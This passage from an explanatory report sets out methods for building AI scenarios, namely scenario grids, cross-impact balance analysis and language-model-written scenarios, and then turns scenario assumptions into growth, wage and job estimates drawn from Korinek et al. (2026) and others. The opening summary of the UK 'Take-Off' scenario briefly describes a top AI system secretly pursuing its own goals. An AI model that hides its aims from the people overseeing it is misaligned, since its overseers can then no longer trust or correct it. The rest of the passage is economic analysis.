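In "Slow Burn", AI progress slows after 2028, organisations give AI little autonomy, and the economy gains little. In "Open Frontier", progress also slows, but cheap models that anyone can download spread widely, which helps both small firms and criminals. In "Augmented Growth", AI could do most remote work, but firms mostly use it to produce more, and unemployment is stable. In "Transformation Economy", AI is equally capable, two American companies dominate, and only half of the displaced workers find new jobs. In "Take-Off", AI outperforms experts at virtually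 everything, and the top system is secretly pursuing its own goals.

The 2026 set no longer includes a scenario in which AI is highly capable but little used. The 2023 set had one, "Unpredictable Advanced AI", which combined top capability with a score of only 2 for use. In the 2026 table, every scenario with a capability score of 3 or more has an adoption score of at least 4. The Government Office for Science acknowledges that it generally assumed more capable AI would bring more adoption, and that limited access, law or habit could keep adoption low even when capability is high. A department relying on the UK set alone would have to add such a scenario, which is close to the "baseline diffusion" scenario on which the IMF workshop spent half its time.

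The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank, used the same method on a larger scale for *Advanced AI: Possible Futures* (2025). It cut 25 candidate factors to nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI can speed up AI research threefold and whether powerful open models exist. Nine questions give 512 combinations of answers. The team worked through pairs and triplets of answers instead of whole combinations, then grouped the remaining combinations into about ten stories.

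CFG also published some of its reasons for discarding combinations. It dropped a US–China arms race without automated AI research because it doubted that governments would treat AI as a security priority without the rapid gains such research brings. The UK team evidently disagreed, since its "Open Frontier" scenario combines slow AI progress with high US–China tension and a conflict in East Asia. CFG also dropped powerful open models without large-scale misuse because it considered that future less useful to policymakers, though not unlikely. A finance ministry might well find it useful, because free, powerful and mostly harmless AI could greatly affect its tax base.

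### Cross-impact balances

Grids and morphological tables show only whether two states can occur together. In cross-impact balance analysis, experts score how strongly each state of one driver promotes or hinders each state of another, usually on a scale from −3 (strongly hinders) to +3 (strongly promotes). *Properties of Cross-Impact Balance Analysis* (Weimer-Jehle, 2009) sets out the rule for combining the scores.

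Let z be a combination, with z_i the state of driver i, and let M_ij(k, l) be the score for the influence of state k of driver i on state l of driver j. The total score for state l of driver j is

score(j, l) = Σ M_ij(z_i, l), added up over all the other drivers i.

The combination is self-consistent if every driver is already in its best-scoring state:

score(j, z_j) ≥ score(j, l) for every driver j and every state l it could take.

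Put simply, nothing in the combination is pushing any driver somewhere else. Ties are allowed.

The following matrix is an invented example with three drivers, each with two states: AI is very capable or less capable, regulation is strict or loose, and public trust in AI is high or low. Each number shows how strongly the state on the left promotes the state at the top. The opposite of the state at the top gets the same number with the sign reversed, so that each pair sums to zero, as Weimer-Jehle recommends.

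| Influence of | on very capable AI | on strict regulation | on high trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very capable AI | | +1 | +1 |
| Less capable AI | | 0 | −2 |
| Strict regulation | −1 | | +1 |
| Loose regulation | +2 | | −2 |
| High trust | +2 | 0 | |
| Low trust | −1 | +1 | |

The invented experts think that loose rules speed AI up considerably but lead to scandals that destroy trust. They also think that a trusting public brings customers and investment, and that both powerful AI and public distrust make politicians want stricter rules.

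When the effects on a driver are added up, a positive total favours very capable AI, strict regulation or high trust, and a negative total favours the opposite. In the combination of very capable AI, loose regulation and low trust, capability gets +2 from loose regulation and −1 from low trust, for a total of +1, so it stays high. Trust gets +1 from capable AI and −2 from loose regulation, for a total of −1, so it stays low. But regulation gets +1 from capable AI and +1 from low trust, and the total of +2 favours strict regulation, so the combination fails. The same sums for all eight combinations give the results below.

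| Capability | Regulation | Trust | Totals for capability, regulation, trust | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Strict | High | +1, +1, +2 | Self-consistent |
| High | Strict | Low | −2, +2, +2 | Capability and trust would change |
| High | Loose | High | +4, +1, −1 | Regulation and trust would change |
| High | Loose | Low | +1, +2, −1 | Regulation would change |
| Low | Strict | High | +1, 0, −1 | Capability and trust would change |
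| Low | Strict | Low | −2, +1, −1 | Self-consistent |
| Low | Loose | High | +4, 0, −4 | Capability and trust would change |
| Low | Loose | Low | +1, +1, −4 | Capability and regulation would change |

Two of the eight combinations remain. AI is powerful and trusted in one, and weaker and distrusted in the other. Both have strict regulation because the experts entered no influence that favours loose rules, but the ministry could easily mistake this result for a finding about politics.

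Weimer-Jehle also describes what happens when planners start from an inconsistent combination and let its drivers move. If they start again with capable AI, loose rules and low trust, regulation becomes strict, which puts both capability and trust under pressure to change. The economy settles into a future with weaker, distrusted AI if developers slow down first, or one with capable, trusted AI if strict rules reassure the public first. If both change at once, they keep switching back and forth indefinitely. The list of self-consistent futures stays the same, but which one arrives may depend on whether developers or the public react faster, and a ministry could influence that.

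In Weimer-Jehle's example, five acquaintances influence each other's opinions on some public question. With three possible opinions each, there are 3^5 = 243 combinations, and only two are self-consistent. In both, two of the acquaintances, Tom and Ray, hold the same opinion, though neither influences the other directly. Indirect links like this are easy to miss when a team looks at one pair at a time.

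The method requires many expert judgements. With n drivers that have s states each, experts have to fill n(n − 1)s² cells. That is 24 cells in the invented example, and it would be 750 for the UK's six uncertainties on five-point scales.

The procedure can also produce no scenarios. Suppose strict rules build trust, a trusting public lets the rules lapse, loose rules lead to scandals, and distrust brings strict rules back. If capability plays no part, no combination of rules and trust is stable, so the procedure returns an empty list. Yet that cycle is a believable future, and a ministry might want to prepare for it.

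Ross and Ross (2026), in *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance*, warn that a combination of states can fit the scores and still be hard to justify when somebody tries to write the narrative.

### When drivers depend on each other

A common objection to grids and morphological tables is that they treat drivers as independent, which they seldom are. If capability and adoption always rose together, two corners of a grid built on them would be impossible, and the other two scenarios would differ only in how high both drivers were. Planners who developed all four scenarios would waste half their effort.

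One response is to choose drivers that depend less on one another. CFG picked its nine questions partly for causal independence. It left out job losses and rapid uptake because it considered them mostly consequences of other factors, which avoided the difficulty the UK team created by treating displacement as a driver. But the framework then omits some of what economic planners most want to see, and someone has to work out the job losses separately for each scenario.

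Cross-impact balances address the objection more directly because experts score the dependence between drivers. Ross (2026), who uses the method in work on energy policy, describes it in *From transient shocks to unexpected outcomes* as structured expert judgement and cautions against treating its output as if it came from a model checked against data.

It can also be useful to keep combinations that go against the usual link between drivers. Capable AI normally goes with high adoption, so a scenario that combines it with low adoption makes planners ask what could keep adoption low. A weak link does not justify dropping a combination, and even a strong link may not hold in a new situation. Teams can safely delete combinations that are contradictory by definition. For example, if a team defines "strict regulation" as a ban on AI in offices, strict regulation and widespread AI use in offices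 cannot occur together.

### Losing the surprise that matters

The more serious worry is that a team asked to discard "implausible" futures will discard the one that later surprises it. People judge plausibility by what they are used to, and scenarios are supposed to correct for that. Kahn's point that nobody can be sure what an unknown future rules out applies especially to this step, whose purpose is to rule futures out.

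In the invented matrix, changing one number is enough to change which futures are self-consistent. Suppose a second group of experts thinks that very capable AI makes governments relax the rules for fear of falling behind their rivals. They change the influence of capable AI on strict regulation from +1 to −2 and leave every other number as it was. The trusted, regulated future, which is the most comfortable one, is no longer self-consistent, because governments would loosen the rules. The most alarming future, which combines capable AI with loose rules and low trust, becomes self-consistent. It looks rather like the UK's "Take-Off" scenario, which has an arms race, light regulation and mass protests.

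Ross proposes using such disagreements. Planners can run the analysis with several matrices, each representing a different view of how the world works. They can apply a one-off shock to the system and see whether it recovers. Or they can treat every score as uncertain, draw thousands of slightly different matrices at random and collect the outcomes that the central matrix misses. An outcome that appears under every matrix is fairly safe to plan around. If it appears under only some, planners can see which judgement it depends on. Ross stresses that an outcome's frequency in these runs is not its probability. The approach also can't identify a driver that nobody thought to include.

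Outside reviewers can also restore futures that the scenarios left out. CFG had assumed that an AI arms race would end in open conflict. Experts who read the draft pointed out that rival powers might instead settle into a long standoff, and CFG wrote both endings.

Abdelwahed and colleagues would have a program, Polyscene, make the choice instead of a workshop. It starts from a description of who can do what to whom and searches for every outcome that a short chain of events can reach, without ranking any by likelihood. They gave it the relations among six countries at the start of 2021 and allowed five events. It produced eight scenarios with wars between five of the 15 possible pairs of countries, including all three wars that had broken out among them by the start of 2026. In a second test, on shipping, it found the blockage of the Suez Canal in 2021 and the later diversion of ships from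 the Red Sea, but not the factory stoppages that followed. These results are encouraging, but the researchers described the possible events after most of them had happened. That presumably made it easier to include the right ones, an advantage nobody has when building scenarios for AI in 2031.

For a team without such software, the most useful safeguard is probably a list of the futures it rejected, with the reason for each. Futures that contradict themselves can be dropped without further review, but those the team merely found unlikely or uninteresting deserve a second look, ideally from someone who wasn't involved in rejecting them.

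### Scenarios written by language models

Planners increasingly ask language models to do some of this work. UNSW BusinessThink's *Tomorrow's decisions need yesterday's wisdom and today's AI* cites a mid-2025 World Economic Forum and OECD survey in which 63 percent of 167 foresight experts reported using AI to develop scenarios. Cost is one reason, and QUT's *Outsmarting uncertainty* puts the saving from using generative AI in strategic foresight at 60 percent.

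Scenarios written by language models can be good enough to work with. In *The Time Machine* (2025), researchers tested a GPT-4 scenario generator in six trials with 222 people. With suitable prompts, more than 70 percent of the scenarios started a discussion and over half contained new ideas. *Investigating the Perception of the Future in GPT-3, -3.5 and GPT-4* (2026) reports that experts could not tell machine-written scenarios about Europe's ecology from human ones. But when researchers asked for scenarios set in 2030, 2040 and 2050, the results differed little between the dates. All these models are old by now, so the findings are more useful for knowing where to look for problems than for judging what current models can do.

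In a scenario set, the differences between the stories matter more than the quality of each one. *Prompting for Policy* (2025) tested language models as economic forecasters by giving them a variety of expert personas. The models were about as accurate as human forecasters, but their answers hardly differed, and removing the personas did not meaningfully change their performance. Such close agreement may be welcome in a forecast, but a ministry that used these personas to write five scenarios would get five that were nearly the same.

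*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) argued more broadly that language models give much the same answers to open-ended requests, and that better training is needed to fix this. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) reexamined three of its main results in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* They found that much of the apparent sameness came from comparing answers to one prompt with answers to unrelated prompts, a standard by which any two answers to the same question will look alike. Some sameness remained after a fairer comparison, so they left open whether the hivemind is real. They also found that changing the prompt reliably produced more varied answers, which helps planners, who can rewrite a prompt but can't retrain a model.

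Some researchers have gone further and replaced the expert panel with language models, as in *An LLM-based Delphi Study to Predict GenAI Evolution* (2025). The models picked out geopolitical tension, economic inequality, regulation and ethics, a sensible list that a human workshop could have produced quickly. The paper lists the models' knowledge cutoffs, biases and sensitivity to starting conditions as limitations.

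Ross and Ross had one model play five experts on Germany's energy transition and fill in a whole cross-impact matrix. The matrix had 15 drivers with three states each and required 1,890 scores, more than most human panels would be willing to complete. Ross and Ross instructed the simulated experts to argue and not to agree too quickly, and kept over 250,000 words of transcript so that anyone can check how the panel reached a score. Using a model makes the method affordable for small teams and easy to repeat. But because one model played all five experts, their disagreements may be shallower than they sound, given the results with economic personas. Ross and Ross mention that different models could play the different experts, which seems worth trying.

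Consistency is the other weak point of machine-written narratives. Abdelwahed and colleagues cite research in which such narratives read smoothly but often contradicted themselves. *Projections of Earth's technosphere* (2024), a study of civilisation's possible long-term futures, guards against this by dividing the work between a language model and people. The model supplied arguments about whether two states could occur together, and people then rated each pair from 0 to 3.

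The finance ministry could similarly draw up its own shortlist of combinations of drivers, give a model a different one each time, and ask for the story of how the country got there. The scenarios would then differ because the drivers differ, regardless of the model's tendencies, and officials could check each story against its combination.

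## Turning assumptions into growth and productivity figures

The finance ministry now has a few scenarios for 2031, each checked for contradictions, but none contains a revenue figure. The ministry can't base a budget on a statement like "AI spreads quickly and takes over much office work." Someone first has to put numbers on how quickly AI spreads, how much office work it takes over and how much cheaper that work becomes, and then calculate the effect on the economy.

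*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) makes that calculation for the United States up to 2030. Anthropic, the AI company that makes Claude, published the paper in September 2026. Anton Korinek, who wrote the 2023 paper on three AGI futures, now works there as an economist. The company has an interest in what people believe about AI and the economy, and some of the starting data come from its own product. But the paper includes its equations and inputs, and anyone can change the main assumptions in an online tool. Economists outside the company commented on a draft, though Anthropic did not ask them to endorse the results.

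### Five numbers for each scenario

The model starts from tasks and splits each one into instances, the individual times someone does it. For example, reviewing contracts is a task, and reviewing one contract is an instance. A law firm may give some reviews to AI and leave others to its lawyers, so AI can spread through a task gradually. Five numbers describe AI in each scenario.

| Input | Meaning | Modest, 2030 | Substantial, 2030 | Extreme, 2030 |
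|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks affected (m) | Share of the economy's work, weighted by pay, that lies in tasks AI affects | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Adoption (d) | Share of the instances of those tasks done with AI | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Gain per task (a) | How much cheaper AI makes each of those instances, on a log scale | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| Automation share | Share of the AI instances that AI does alone | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
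| New-task ratio | New tasks for people per task automated | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 |

On the log scale, a gain of 0.30 means work with AI is about 35 percent more productive. A gain of 0.45 makes it 57 percent more productive, or 36 percent cheaper, and a gain of 0.80 makes it more than twice as productive.

There is evidence for where these numbers stand today. For tasks affected, Korinek and colleagues estimated 0.14 for mid-2026, using records of which occupational tasks people already do with Claude. For adoption, they started from a Census Bureau survey in which 18 percent of firms used AI in late 2025, but chose 0.10 because firms that use AI do so for few of their tasks. Field trials and experience at leading firms suggest a gain per task of 0.30 to 0.45. An estimate from conversations with Claude was much higher, at 1.6, which means work done almost five times as productively. The gain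 per task in the extreme scenario is only half the 1.6 figure.

The values for 2030 are assumptions. Those for tasks affected range from the low end to near the high end of published ratings of what language models could do, and the team simply chose those for adoption. Both follow S-shaped curves from 2026 to 2030.

The model always multiplies these two inputs together, so their product, AI's share of the economy's work, matters more than either input alone. By these figures, that share was about 1.4 percent in mid-2026. Over three and a half years, it rises to 4 percent in the modest scenario, 12 percent in the substantial one and 30 percent in the extreme one. The share nearly triples even in the modest scenario, and it grows 21-fold in the extreme one.

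Such percentages can measure what AI is capable of doing or what it actually does, as a share of either cognitive work or all work. About 62 percent of American workers are in what the paper calls cognitive occupations, meaning management, professional, sales and office jobs. The paper's companion web page, Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, describes AI in the substantial scenario as "capable of doing half of all knowledge work," which is 30 of those 62 percentage points. In the extreme scenario, AI actually does almost half of cognitive work. Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) gave the extreme figure as nearly a third of the economy's work, which is the same amount measured against all jobs.

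Converting survey answers into model inputs also requires care. Korinek and colleagues surveyed 10,980 American adults. One question asked when AI would do each of eight tasks, from routine emails to a Nobel-level discovery, as well as a professional. The median respondent expected six of the eight by 2030, which the team converted into a value of 0.44 for tasks affected, close to the extreme scenario. But the survey also asked employed people what share of their own working hours would go to tasks AI could do about as well as they could. The median answer among cognitive workers was 27 percent. Converted in the same way, that would give about 0.17, less than in the modest scenario. The paper reports that the public's answers imply a GDP gain of 8.6 percent, close to the substantial scenario, but this figure depends a good deal on which question the team used.

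### The rule for productivity

Suppose a task accounts for 1 percent of all spending and its cost falls by 10 percent. The economy can then produce about 0.1 percent more from the same labour and capital. This is Hulten's theorem, and Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, applied it to AI. Adding up the savings over all the tasks done with AI gives

TFP gain ≈ labour share × m × d × a

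The labour share is there because m measures tasks by their share of total pay, and pay is only 60 percent of income. In the substantial scenario, the sum is

0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.032

Under this rule, AI raises TFP by about 3 percent. The rule is an approximation that becomes less accurate as the numbers grow. In the extreme scenario, it gives a little over 14 percent, while the full model gives 13.4 percent.

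The rule does not include the automation share. A contract review that costs a third less saves the same amount whether AI does it alone or helps a lawyer do it faster.

### Why GDP rises by more than TFP

GDP in the substantial scenario is 8.3 percent higher than it would be without AI. That is well over twice the gain in TFP, and most of the difference comes from capital. When AI takes over an instance of a task, the firm pays for computing power instead of a person's time. The economy then needs more machines, and investors supply them because returns are higher. In the model, most displaced workers eventually do other work, so the country ends up with nearly as many people working as before and considerably more equipment.

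Extra capital accounts for roughly two thirds of the 8.3 percent gain in GDP. The capital stock is 13.8 percent larger than it would be without AI, and capital earns a little over 40 percent of income, so the extra capital contributes more than 5 percentage points. TFP contributes about 3 points, and higher unemployment subtracts about half a point.

The automation share and the new-task ratio, which had no effect on TFP, matter a lot here. Suppose the finance ministry turns two of the UK scenarios with equally capable AI, "Augmented Growth" and "Transformation Economy", into numbers. In both, it assumes that AI affects half of all tasks, with adoption at 0.4 and a gain per task of 0.6. It changes only the automation share and the new-task ratio. Korinek and colleagues' equations, leaving out unemployment, give these results.

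| | Mostly augmentation | Mostly automation |
|---|---|---|
| Automation share (invented) | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| New-task ratio (invented) | 0.5 | 0 |
| TFP above the no-AI path | 6.5% | 6.5% |
| GDP above the no-AI path | 12% | 24% |
| Labour share | 58% | 49% |
| Total wages above the no-AI path | 8.5% | 1.4% |

The automated economy gains twice as much GDP, but hardly any of the gain goes to the wages that the ministry taxes. If the ministry multiplied GDP growth by its usual ratio of wage tax to GDP, it would wrongly expect more wage tax revenue from the automated economy than from the other one.

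### Results for 2030

The published scenarios give the following results for the beginning of 2030. Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to them.

| | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP above the no-AI path | – | 1.6% | 8.3% | 32.4% |
| GDP growth over the last 12 months | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| TFP above the no-AI path | – | 0.7% | 3.1% | 13.4% |
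| Capital stock above the no-AI path | – | 2.3% | 13.8% | 56.3% |
| Labour share | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |

The modest result equals about ten months of ordinary growth. Growth of 5.4 percent would exceed the 4.7 percent reached in 1999, the best year of the 1990s dot-com boom. At 15.4 percent a year, income per person would double about every five years, compared with every 35 years over the past century.

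In the substantial scenario, more than two fifths of the gain arrives in the last twelve months, and in the extreme scenario nearly half does. The gain comes late because the team chose S-shaped curves, and this makes the results sensitive to timing. If adoption ran a year behind the substantial scenario, GDP in 2030 would be closer to 5 percent than 8 percent above the no-AI path.

The labour share falls because the whole wage for an automated instance goes to the owners of capital, however small the saving. The model's figures can be roughly reproduced by multiplying the share of work AI does by the automation share, taking off the part that new tasks replace, and multiplying by 0.6. In the substantial scenario, this gives 0.12 × 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.6, or about 4 percentage points, compared with 3.9 in the model. According to the paper, a fall of this size is slightly less than the decline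 in the American labour share over the four decades after 1980.

Anthropic reports that some of the outside economists thought the extreme scenario was better read as a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understated what the data already show.

### Where the published estimates part ways

Acemoglu's estimate is one of the lowest, although it comes from nearly the same formula. The table applies the rule to both sets of inputs.

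| | Labour share | m | d | a | TFP gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 0.57 | 0.199 | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.7% in ten years |
| Modest | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.7% by 2030 |
| Substantial | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 3.2% by 2030 |
| Extreme | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 14.4% by 2030 |

For Acemoglu, m is the share of work that AI could do, d is the part of that work that firms would find worth automating, and a is the average saving in early studies of call-centre workers and writing tasks. A 27 percent saving is strictly 0.31 on the log scale, which would bring the result to 0.8 percent. The modest scenario reaches about the same result sooner.

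The substantial scenario's figure is between four and five times Acemoglu's because its values for tasks affected, adoption and the gain per task are each about 1.5 to 1.75 times as high, and these inputs are multiplied together. Moderate disagreements about each input can therefore produce a large disagreement about the total. The scenario and Acemoglu also differ on how quickly the gains arrive, with Acemoglu allowing ten years.

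Acemoglu keeps his estimate low because, as *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) explains, most of the evidence on savings comes from tasks that are fairly easy for AI, and harder tasks that depend on context should bring smaller savings. This caution was sensible when the evidence came from 2023 chatbots. It is less convincing now that leading models can complete software tasks that take a person many hours, though those tasks also suit AI.

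Some of the gap comes from how researchers read the same source. Arnon (2025) applies Acemoglu's framework in *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth*, a study for the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group that analyses US fiscal policy. Arnon finds that AI could affect 40 percent of GDP, twice Acemoglu's figure. Both use ratings that sort tasks into five groups by how much of each task AI could do. The middle group contains tasks that AI could do 50 to 90 percent of, and it has a score of 0.5 on a simplified scale. Acemoglu reads that score as 50 percent and excludes the group, because only tasks above 50 percent count. Arnon uses the original definition and includes the group at 70 percent. Arnon also weights tasks in the next group up at 95 percent, compared with Acemoglu's 75 percent.

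Arnon then adds an adoption timetable based on how firms took up earlier technologies such as the internet and cloud computing. In the resulting projection, TFP and GDP are 1.5 percent higher by 2035, and AI's contribution to annual growth peaks at 0.2 percentage points in 2032. Korinek and colleagues describe a Penn Wharton projection as comparable to their substantial scenario, but a gain of 1.5 percent by 2035 looks much closer to their modest one.

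At the other extreme, *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) keeps Acemoglu's 19.9 percent of tasks and 57 percent labour share but arrives at a gain of about 20 percent over ten years. This is 28 times Acemoglu's figure, for two reasons. The calculation uses a productivity gain of 175 percent per task, projected from experiments with consultants, data analysts and managers. It also leaves out Acemoglu's factor of 0.23, and so assumes that firms use AI for every task it could do.

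The units are also a problem, because Hulten's theorem requires a cost reduction and no cost can fall by 175 percent. A 175 percent productivity gain makes a worker 2.75 times as productive, which cuts the cost of the work by about 64 percent, or 1.0 on the log scale. Using 1.0 instead of 1.75 lowers the estimate from 20 percent to between 11 and 12 percent, and restoring the factor of 0.23 lowers it to below 3 percent. That is still several times Acemoglu's figure, but much closer to it.

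These estimates all multiply the same four numbers, so even the large ones miss any effect the formula leaves out. *contra acemoglu on ai*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that Acemoglu claims to cover AI's whole effect on the economy but sets aside the most important channels. Its main example is research. If AI helped scientists make discoveries faster, productivity growth could double without any of the task savings in the formula. This is a fair objection to treating 0.7 percent as a ceiling.

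### Models in which growth can explode

Other models allow for much faster growth. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review of the arguments, defines explosive growth as roughly ten times today's rate. One well-known threshold is 30 percent a year for the world economy. According to the review, standard growth models generally predict explosive growth once AI can replace people in most or all tasks.

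Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, work through the mathematics of Korinek's three futures. They rank tasks by how much computing power a machine needs to do them, and assume that machines become able to do more demanding tasks over time. As long as labour is scarce, each additional machine brings a smaller benefit.

Once machines can do everything, output depends simply on how many machines there are. Doubling the machines doubles the output, part of which pays for more machines. In Korinek and Suh's model, the long-run growth rate is then

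growth = (output per unit of capital − depreciation − impatience) ÷ reluctance to postpone consumption

With their values, growth is (0.5 − 0.1 − 0.04) ÷ 2 = 0.18, or 18 percent a year, compared with about 2 percent in their business-as-usual scenario. The result depends heavily on how much a unit of capital produces. If it produced 0.4 instead of 0.5, growth would be 13 percent.

Growth of 18 percent is extraordinary but steady. For growth to keep accelerating, the model needs another feedback loop. Korinek and Suh add one in an extension where machines also do research. Better technology increases both output and research, and the additional research improves technology further. With enough automation, growth then accelerates without limit. In another extension, production also requires something in fixed supply, such as land or minerals, and growth eventually stalls even with full automation.

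The 2026 model cannot produce an explosion, for several reasons. One is that AI affects only cognitive work, so the physical tasks it can't do hold back the rest of the economy. With the paper's assumption about how tasks combine, the exact version of the productivity rule is

TFP relative to the no-AI path = 1 ÷ [1 − labour share × m × d × (1 − e^(−a/2))]²

Now suppose AI does all cognitive work, so that m × d is 0.624, and does it at no cost, which makes the gain infinite. The formula gives 1 ÷ (1 − 0.6 × 0.624)², so TFP would level off at about 2.6 times its no-AI level. *Bridging Distant Ideas* describes a similar result in a model by Jones and Tonetti, in which machines can take over both production and research but the tasks left to people slow growth.

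Research plays a very limited role in the 2026 model. The country spends a given share of GDP on research, so research spending rises with GDP. If GDP is 5 percent higher, new ideas raise TFP by at most 1.05 percent a year instead of 1.00. Ideas also get harder to find as their stock grows. In the extreme scenario, the stock of ideas in 2030 is only 0.6 percent higher than it would have been without AI.

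The small effect of research, which Korinek and colleagues call surprising, follows mostly from how they set up the model, as they partly acknowledge. The model fixes the paths of tasks affected, adoption and the gain per task in advance, and nothing that AI discovers can make AI itself better. They say their research effects are "likely a lower bound". In a 2026 model that Korinek co-authored with Davidson, Halperin and Houlden, AI research does produce explosive acceleration.

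Anthropic says the extreme scenario would probably require AI that improves itself, but the model doesn't include that process. Setting the gain per task at 0.80 assumes that self-improvement has already happened. The model can then calculate how such capable AI would affect GDP, but not how soon that AI will arrive.

### How easily the economy can add capital

Korinek and colleagues describe the supply of extra machines with a single number, the elasticity of capital supply, which is the percentage by which the capital stock grows for each 1 percent rise in what capital earns. They use 3 and test three other values, including 1, where investors respond weakly, and infinity, where investors provide any amount of capital at the usual return.

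| Elasticity of capital supply | 1 | 3 | 6 | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substantial: GDP above the no-AI path | 6.4% | 8.3% | 9.1% | 10.0% |
| Substantial: average wage against the no-AI path | −1.6% | +2.1% | +3.7% | +5.6% |
| Extreme: GDP above the no-AI path | 21.3% | 32.4% | 37.2% | 43.3% |
| Extreme: average wage against the no-AI path | −9.2% | +9.7% | +18.3% | +30.1% |
| Extreme: labour share | 41.2% | 45.2% | 46.9% | 49.1% |

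Even when the assumptions about AI are the same, GDP in the extreme scenario ranges from 21 to 43 percent above the no-AI path. That range is wider than the GDP gain in the substantial scenario, so the decimal in "32.4 percent" adds little useful information.

The change of sign in wages is more troubling. Workers and owners of capital share the gain in productivity between them, roughly according to

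labour share × rise in wages + capital share × rise in the return to capital ≈ TFP gain

In the substantial scenario, workers and owners of capital share a gain of about 3 points. When capital is scarce, with an elasticity of 1, the cost of renting it rises by about 9 percent. Because capital's share is 0.4, its owners receive more than 3.5 points, which exceeds the entire gain, so wages fall. When capital is plentiful, its return doesn't change and workers receive the entire gain.

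This uncertainty matters more to the finance ministry than the range for GDP. In the extreme scenario, total wages (GDP multiplied by the labour share) could be about 17 percent below the no-AI path or about 17 percent above it. Even if the ministry knew exactly what AI would be capable of, it would not know whether its main source of revenue would grow or shrink.

Different values are defensible. Korinek and colleagues chose 3 because much of the new capital would be computing equipment, which investors around the world finance and builders can install in a year or two. They admit that five years of saving at historical rates would not provide that much capital. Electricity shortages would also support a lower value, at least up to 2030. They add that their model doesn't yet link the return on capital to the economy's growth rate, and that doing so could raise the return substantially. Under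 the sharing rule, a higher return would leave less for wages. A ministry that depends on wage tax should probably run every scenario at 1 as well as 3.

### What the model leaves out

Korinek and colleagues acknowledge their omissions but mostly don't say how each would change the results, so the directions of effect given below are partly judgement.

| Left out | How it would work | Likely effect on GDP by 2030 |
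|---|---|---|
| Demand shortfalls | People who lose wages spend less, so other firms sell less and hire less | Lower, especially in the extreme scenario |
| Spending on data centres | Construction adds to demand while it lasts | Higher during the boom, lower if it ends suddenly |
| Financial disruption | A crash makes investors unwilling to pay for new capital | Lower |
| Robotics | Machines take over physical work too | Higher, but with less work for displaced people to move into |
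| Feedback from AI research | AI improves AI, which raises capability faster than assumed | Higher, possibly by a great deal |

The model's most serious gap for the next few years is probably its treatment of demand, because everything the economy can produce is assumed to sell. In the extreme scenario, total wages hardly change while capital income rises by 81 percent, and the owners of capital would have to spend or invest nearly all of that gain to keep the economy running at capacity. They might do so, since the economy would need huge investments. If they spent or invested less, the output gain would fall short of 32 percent and unemployment would be higher than in the model.

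A financial crash would hurt the economy by reducing investment. The capital-supply test gives a rough idea of the size of the effect, because a crash would resemble a move towards the low end of the table. In the substantial scenario, moving from 3 to 1 lowers GDP by about 2 points. A real crash would probably lower it further, since it would also reduce demand.

Robotics would remove the bottleneck that limits growth in the model. It would also undo one of the model's more comforting results, that wages outside the cognitive occupations rise in every scenario because machines can't do that work. The paper stops at 2030 largely because robotics could change these results, so the ministry should not extend the paper's curves to 2035.

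The results could change most if AI speeds up its own development. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) reports that AI systems now write most of the code at the companies that build them, and says they are on track to automate most AI research and development within a few years. It argues that preliminary evidence suggests progress could then speed up so much that years of advances take months or less, but stresses how uncertain this is.

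If that happened before 2030, the smooth curves for tasks affected and the gain per task would be wrong, and the extreme scenario might not be extreme enough. Adoption would still take time, and so would building the machines. The ministry could test this case by keeping adoption at the substantial scenario's 0.40 and raising the other two inputs to their extreme values. The productivity rule then gives 0.6 × 0.50 × 0.40 × 0.80, or about 10 percent, which is three times the substantial scenario's gain.

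## Estimating effects on jobs and wages

The finance ministry cannot tell from a GDP figure how many people will be earning taxable wages, or in which jobs. Korinek and colleagues estimate this with the labour side of their model, which tracks workers month by month as AI takes over tasks. Automation lowers the demand for workers in some occupations, and new tasks restore part of it. Workers who are no longer needed have to find jobs elsewhere, and unemployment depends on how long that takes and how quickly pay adjusts.

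### From automated tasks to fewer jobs

Korinek and colleagues divide workers into cognitive occupations (62.4 percent of American workers) and all others, such as construction and care work (37.6 percent). In their analysis, AI doesn't change the size of the labour force, so once everyone has found work again, the other occupations have gained as many workers as the cognitive ones have lost.

Other occupations want more workers because AI makes the country richer without making bricklayers any faster. Anthropic gives the example of construction: if AI speeds up designs and permits, more projects go ahead and builders have to hire. To a first approximation,

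extra workers wanted in other occupations ≈ (1 − ρ) × ψ × m × d + (1 − σ) × (1 − ψ) × m × d × a

Here m is tasks affected, d is adoption and a is the gain per task, as in the growth calculation. The automation share is ψ, and the new-task ratio is ρ. σ is the percentage by which demand for a task rises when it becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to other tasks. Korinek and colleagues set σ at 0.5.

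The first part of the formula is the work that shifts to machines, minus the new tasks that people gain. The second part comes from augmentation. For example, a lawyer using AI spends less time on each contract, but contracts also become cheaper, so clients order more. With σ at 0.5, the extra orders take up half the time saved, and the other half frees workers for other work.

In the substantial scenario, AI does 12 percent of the economy's work, so the sum is

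0.75 × 0.75 × 0.12 + 0.5 × 0.25 × 0.12 × 0.45 = 0.0675 + 0.0068 ≈ 0.074

Employers in other occupations want about 7.4 percent more workers. The cognitive group is larger, so the same number of people is only about 4.5 percent of it (0.074 × 0.376 ÷ 0.624).

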